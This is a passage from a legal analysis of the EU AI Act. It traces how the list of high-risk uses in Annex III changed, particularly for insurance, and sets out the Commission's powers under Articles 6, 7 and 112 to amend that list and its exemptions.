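The draft helps less when the provider describes its product honestly but the customer uses it differently, because the draft distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this problem. A customer takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of an exempt system so that it becomes high-risk, as an employer might by adapting a CV-sorting tool to rank applicants. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then help with documentation, known limitations and technical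 access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Under the draft guidelines, providers in doubt should ask the Commission's AI Act service desk or a market surveillance authority. The guidelines will not bind the courts, but they will influence disputes about exemptions because Article 80 requires authorities to use them, together with the four conditions, when reviewing a provider's classification.

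## The list of high-risk uses and the power to change it

The exemptions in Article 6(3) apply only to systems with a use listed in Annex III. The general approach deleted three uses from the Commission's version of that list and added two.

| Use | Commission proposal, 2021 | General approach, 2022 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of deepfakes by police | Listed | Deleted | Not listed |
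| Crime analytics (searching large data sets about people for hidden patterns) | Listed | Deleted | Not listed |
| Checking whether travel documents are genuine | Listed | Deleted | Not listed |
| Safety components of critical digital infrastructure | Not listed | Added | Listed |
| Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Not listed | Added, except for small firms' own systems | Listed, with no exception for small firms |
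| Biometrics | Remote identification | Remote identification | Remote identification, categorisation by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |

The final Act kept all five changes. It also went further than the Council on biometrics.

### The deleted uses

The Council of the EU's covering note lists the three deletions but gives no reasons for them. The Parliament also deleted deepfake detection, but it wanted to keep crime analytics and document checks and extend both entries to EU agencies and bodies working on behalf of the authorities. According to the Council, both points were still open in September 2023. The Council eventually prevailed on both.

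The deletions remove fewer systems from the high-risk list than the table suggests, because other entries still cover some of them. When police test whether a video is a deepfake, they often want to know whether they can rely on it, and the Act still lists tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. A crime-analytics system that profiles suspects also remains high-risk under the entry on profiling in criminal investigations. Software that only links people through shared phone numbers or addresses is more likely to fall outside the list, although a court might consider even that profiling.

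The deletion of document checks from the list is clearer. The final Act lists systems that detect, recognise or identify people in border control, but expressly excludes the verification of travel documents. An officer can recheck a passport that the software rejects, which limits the harm. The exclusion is less certain in asylum cases, because the Act also lists tools that help authorities assess the reliability of evidence, which may include a passport.

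### Biometrics and the reworded entries

Under biometrics, the Council's general approach listed only remote identification systems, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Elsewhere, it listed emotion detection, but only by police and migration authorities. The final Act's biometrics section adds emotion recognition by any user, where the law permits it, and systems that infer sensitive characteristics from biometric data. It therefore includes a shop camera that estimates customers' moods, which the Council's list did not. The final Act's entry on remote identification excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

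The Council also narrowed several entries that it kept. The Commission had listed software for "advertising vacancies", which Poland had questioned. The general approach covered only targeted job advertisements, where the software influences who sees the vacancy. The Council also limited the entry on allocating work to systems that use a worker's behaviour or personal traits. Under this entry, a ride-hailing app would be high-risk if it favoured drivers with high acceptance rates, but not if it sent the nearest driver. The final Act kept both limits.

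Other edits widened the list. The Council extended the law-enforcement entries to systems used on behalf of the police, so that an authority could not avoid the rules by hiring a contractor. During the negotiations, the Parliament added more uses, including monitoring students for cheating in exams, sorting emergency patients by urgency and influencing how people vote.

### Critical digital infrastructure

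The Slovenian draft of November 2021 expanded the high-risk list to include systems that control digital infrastructure or serve as its safety components. It also added systems that control emissions and pollution, according to the Council of the EU's summary. The general approach dropped the pollution entry and narrowed the digital infrastructure entry to safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which covers services such as data centres, cloud computing and internet exchange points.

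The entry is narrower than its name suggests. Recital 55 of the final Act gives fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre as an example of a safety component, and excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. AI used only to detect hackers in a data centre's network is therefore not high-risk under this entry, even though an attack might do more damage than a fire.

The Digital Omnibus narrowed the critical infrastructure entry again without changing Annex III. Its new definition of "safety component" applies to the whole Act, so it affects critical infrastructure as well as products. Software that spreads traffic across a data centre's servers would normally be outside the list because it only optimises performance, but it might be included if an emergency-call service depended on it.

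### How insurance joined the list

The Commission's proposal did not list insurance as a high-risk use. Slovenia added it in November 2021, and its summary described the entry as AI "for insurance purposes". That phrase is broad enough to include car and home insurance, and handling claims as well as setting premiums. The Czech Presidency removed the entry in an early draft, then restored a much narrower version in its fourth text, on 19 October 2022, covering only risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance.

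The general approach exempted systems that micro and small enterprises put into service for their own use. Such enterprises have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The Commission had proposed a similar exemption for credit scoring, and the Council applied its version to both credit scoring and insurance. It would have covered a pricing model that a small insurer built for itself, but not one that a start-up sold to insurers.

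The Parliament's version of the entry had no such exception. It covered systems that make or materially influence decisions on whether a person is eligible for life or health insurance. It might not have covered systems that only set the price, although a high enough premium has the same effect as a refusal. The negotiators chose the Council's wording on risk assessment and pricing but dropped the exception.

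In September 2023 the Spanish Presidency told governments that giving up the exception would help to reach a compromise, and that a harmful system's effect on people's rights would not depend on the size of the company. The second argument is sound for the individual customer, because being wrongly refused by a small insurer is no better than being wrongly refused by a large one. But a small insurer reaches fewer people and has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of compliance. The final law addresses this by easing some of the duties. Small firms may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the Omnibus lets many more of them run a simplified quality management system.

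Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, complained that the legislators had added insurance without an impact assessment. Recital 58 of the Act explains the entry by stating that these systems can significantly affect people's livelihoods and, if poorly designed or used, can infringe their rights and have serious consequences for their life and health, including financial exclusion and discrimination.

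These harms are plausible, and health insurance is at least as important to many people as the bank loans that were already on the list. But the recital gives no estimate of how often they occur, or of how far insurance supervision and anti-discrimination law already prevent them. An impact assessment would normally examine both. The complaint is therefore a fair criticism of how the entry came about, but it does not show that the entry is wrong.

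### Three insurance models

An insurer might use one model to set health premiums, another to set car premiums, and a tool to look for fraudulent claims.

**The health premium model** predicts an applicant's medical costs and uses them to set a price, which is the listed use. The exemptions will rarely apply, because predicting a person's health costs from personal data is profiling. The insurer's best argument may be that its model is not AI. A premium table that actuaries fix by hand probably isn't AI, but a neural network trained on past claims is. The standard regression models that insurers have used for decades are harder to classify.

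In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of the European actuaries' response to the Commission's draft guidelines, Hadjistyllis (2026) writes that the guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act. In practice, this is true for many insurers.

The car premium model is not high-risk. Burning Cost's *EU AI Act insurance pricing* (2026), a blog post for insurers, points out that the entry covers only life and health insurance. Tracking how a customer brakes and how often they drive at night may well be profiling, but the profiling rule applies only to systems that already have a listed use.

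The line between types of insurance is not always so clear. According to Lehtmets (2026), the draft guidelines also address long-term care, personal pensions and credit life insurance, which pays off a loan if the borrower dies. The commercial name of such a product is not enough to determine whether the entry covers it.

**The fraud detector** is the hardest of the three to classify. The entry on credit scoring expressly excludes fraud detection, but the entry on insurance does not. Recital 58 excludes systems for detecting fraud in financial services, but only those "provided for by Union law", which may not include every insurer's own tool. The better argument for excluding the detector is that the insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing, and checking whether a claim is genuine is neither.

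The draft guidelines complicate that argument. *High risk AI in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, quotes the guidelines' definition of risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to "offer, deny, revoke or deliver" insurance services. A tool that sends suspicious hospital bills to an investigator should still fall outside this definition, but one that gives each customer a fraud score, which the insurer then uses to cancel policies or raise premiums, probably falls within it.

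### Adding a use to the list

The Council's third change let the Commission remove uses as well as add them, by delegated act. For additions, Article 7 of the general approach kept the two conditions in the Commission's proposal:

- The systems are intended for use in one of the eight areas of Annex III.
- They pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of systems already on the list, taking into account how severe and how probable the harm is.

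The Council of the EU's text gave nine criteria for assessing the risk. The Commission had to consider:

- the system's intended purpose;
- how widely people use it, or are likely to;
- whether it has already caused harm or serious concern;
- how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect;
- whether those people can realistically avoid the outcome;
- whether they are in a weak position compared with the organisation using the system;
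- how easily anyone can reverse the outcome;
- whether EU law already provides redress or prevents the harm;
- how large and how likely the system's benefits are.

Car insurance pricing shows how the test might work. The Commission would first have to argue that car insurance is an essential private service, the area that already includes credit and health insurance. That is plausible, since the law requires drivers to have liability cover. This requirement also adds to the risk, because people who need a car for work cannot opt out. But drivers can often switch insurers, and EU law already prohibits charging men and women different premiums, which both reduce the risk. The Commission would then have to show that the risk is at least as great as that of systems already listed. The text does not specify whether to compare it with the least risky listed system, a typical one or the most similar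 one, and the choice could decide the result.

The Council did not have to meet the conditions in Article 7 when it added life and health insurance to the high-risk list, because it was amending a bill. If the Commission had wanted to add them later by delegated act, it would have had to compare the risks and consider existing law. Those two steps are much of what Insurance Europe said was missing.

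### Estonia's objection to the benefit criterion

Estonia wanted to delete the last of the nine criteria. In its October 2022 comments, published by the Council of the EU, it argued that the law should reduce a system's risks whatever its benefits. It said that fundamental rights could not be traded for a benefit to individuals or society, and that the criterion would probably breach Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights if it allowed a useful system's risks to go unaddressed.

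The legal argument seems too strong. Article 52 allows limits on many rights if they are necessary and proportionate and serve a genuine public interest, so benefits can be relevant. Estonia's practical argument is better. High-risk status does not ban a system, so a hospital can have both a triage tool's benefits and the safeguards that come with the status. The benefits would justify leaving the tool off the list only if the duties were likely to delay it seriously or keep it off the market. Counting benefits when comparing risks is also odd, because helping many people does not make a system less dangerous to the few it harms.

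The final Act nevertheless kept the criterion and followed the Parliament's proposed wording by including possible improvements in product safety.

### Removing a use from the list

The general approach also set two conditions for removing a use from the list. The systems must "no longer pose any significant risks" to fundamental rights, health or safety, and the removal must not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. Both conditions are in the final Act.

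These conditions are harder to meet than they may appear. If insurers wanted the Commission to remove health insurance pricing from the list, they would have to show that no significant risk remained, not just that most models are fair or that the risk is lower than for credit scoring. The words "no longer" also suggest that something must have changed since the legislators listed the use, such as better technology or a new insurance law. The second condition also suggests this, because taking a use off the list removes the AI Act's safeguards, and if those safeguards still protect people, something else must make up for them.

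The Parliament had proposed an easier test for removing a use from the list. The Commission could have removed a use once it no longer met the conditions for adding it, so a use that had become less risky than the others could have come off the list even if some significant risk remained. Denmark had worried in 2021 that the list could only grow. The removal power that the Council added allows the list to shrink, but the conditions still make growth more likely.

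### What the final Article 7 changed

The final Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the list and, as the Parliament had proposed, modify existing ones. The Commission could use the power to modify to widen an entry that is slightly too narrow, but extending the insurance entry to car insurance would have to meet the same two conditions as adding a new use.

The final list has eleven criteria instead of nine. The Commission must now also consider the data a system processes, especially sensitive personal data, how autonomously the system acts, whether a human can override it, and whether the harm would fall disproportionately on a particular group. These additions resemble criteria in the Parliament's version. They would strengthen the case for listing a system that affects few people, most of them members of one minority.

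The Parliament had also wanted a procedure that let national authorities, the AI Office and the Parliament itself ask the Commission to reassess a use and receive a public, reasoned answer. The final Article 7 does not include it. An authority that finds a dangerous gap in the list can still tell the Commission, but it cannot use Article 7 to demand a decision.

### The power over the exemptions

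The Commission has a separate power to change the four conditions in Article 6(3). Under Article 6(6), it may add or modify a condition if there is concrete and reliable evidence of listed systems that pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Under Article 6(8), no change may reduce overall protection, and changes must be consistent with additions to Annex III.

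The negotiators tightened the rules on this power late in the talks. The September 2023 draft let the Commission "update" the conditions without requiring evidence. The final text requires evidence and distinguishes between changes the Commission may make to relieve providers and changes it must make to protect people.

Removing a use from Annex III frees every system with that use from the high-risk rules, including systems that profile people. A new condition under Article 6(6) could exempt systems in all eight areas, but not those that profile people, because the Commission cannot use this power to change the profiling rule. Health insurers therefore have little to gain from a new condition. To exempt models that price individual customers, the Commission would have to remove or narrow the insurance entry, or the legislators would have to change the law.

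### Why a new area needs a new law

The Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to add whole areas, as Portugal and Spain had suggested in 2021, but the final Act did not allow this. To take Slovakia's example of voice assistants, if one made for lonely people turned out to manipulate its users, the Commission could not list it as high-risk unless it fitted one of the eight areas, however serious the harm. Other parts of the Act, such as the ban on harmful manipulation, might still apply.

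The Commission can act only within the eight areas because the EU treaties allow legislators to delegate only non-essential elements of a law and require them to define the scope of the delegation. Deciding which parts of life should carry the Act's heaviest duties is a political choice, and leaving it entirely to the Commission could have been challenged in court. Some of the areas are broad, however, and "essential private services" in particular leaves considerable room for new uses.

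Article 112 provides a slower way to change the list. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must evaluate whether to add new areas or widen existing ones. It can then propose an amendment, which the Parliament and the Council would have to adopt as a law.

### Reviews, deadlines and the Omnibus

The Commission originally proposed to review Annex III every year. Slovenia's draft changed this to every 24 months, and the general approach kept that interval. The final Article 112 restored the yearly review, as the Parliament wanted, and extended it to the list of banned practices. The Commission must report its findings to the Parliament and the Council but does not have to propose any change, so yearly reviews do not guarantee faster amendments.

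Article 97 also requires the Commission to consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act, and to report on its use of the power at least nine months before the current five-year period ends in the summer of 2029. If the Parliament or the Council revokes the power, delegated acts already in force remain valid. A government that disliked an addition to the list would therefore need to persuade the Council to object in time.

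The Omnibus left Article 7, Article 6(6) to (8) and Article 112 unchanged. It restated parts of Article 97, mainly to add two unrelated powers, and kept the rules on objection and revocation. However, its delay of the high-risk rules makes it unclear when the Commission can first amend the list. Under Article 97, the Commission has had the power to do so since 1 August 2024, but Article 7 is in the part of the Act that applies to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. If the Commission has to wait until then, it will have about 20 months to use the power before the first five-year period ends.

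As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any delegated act that changes Annex III or the four conditions.
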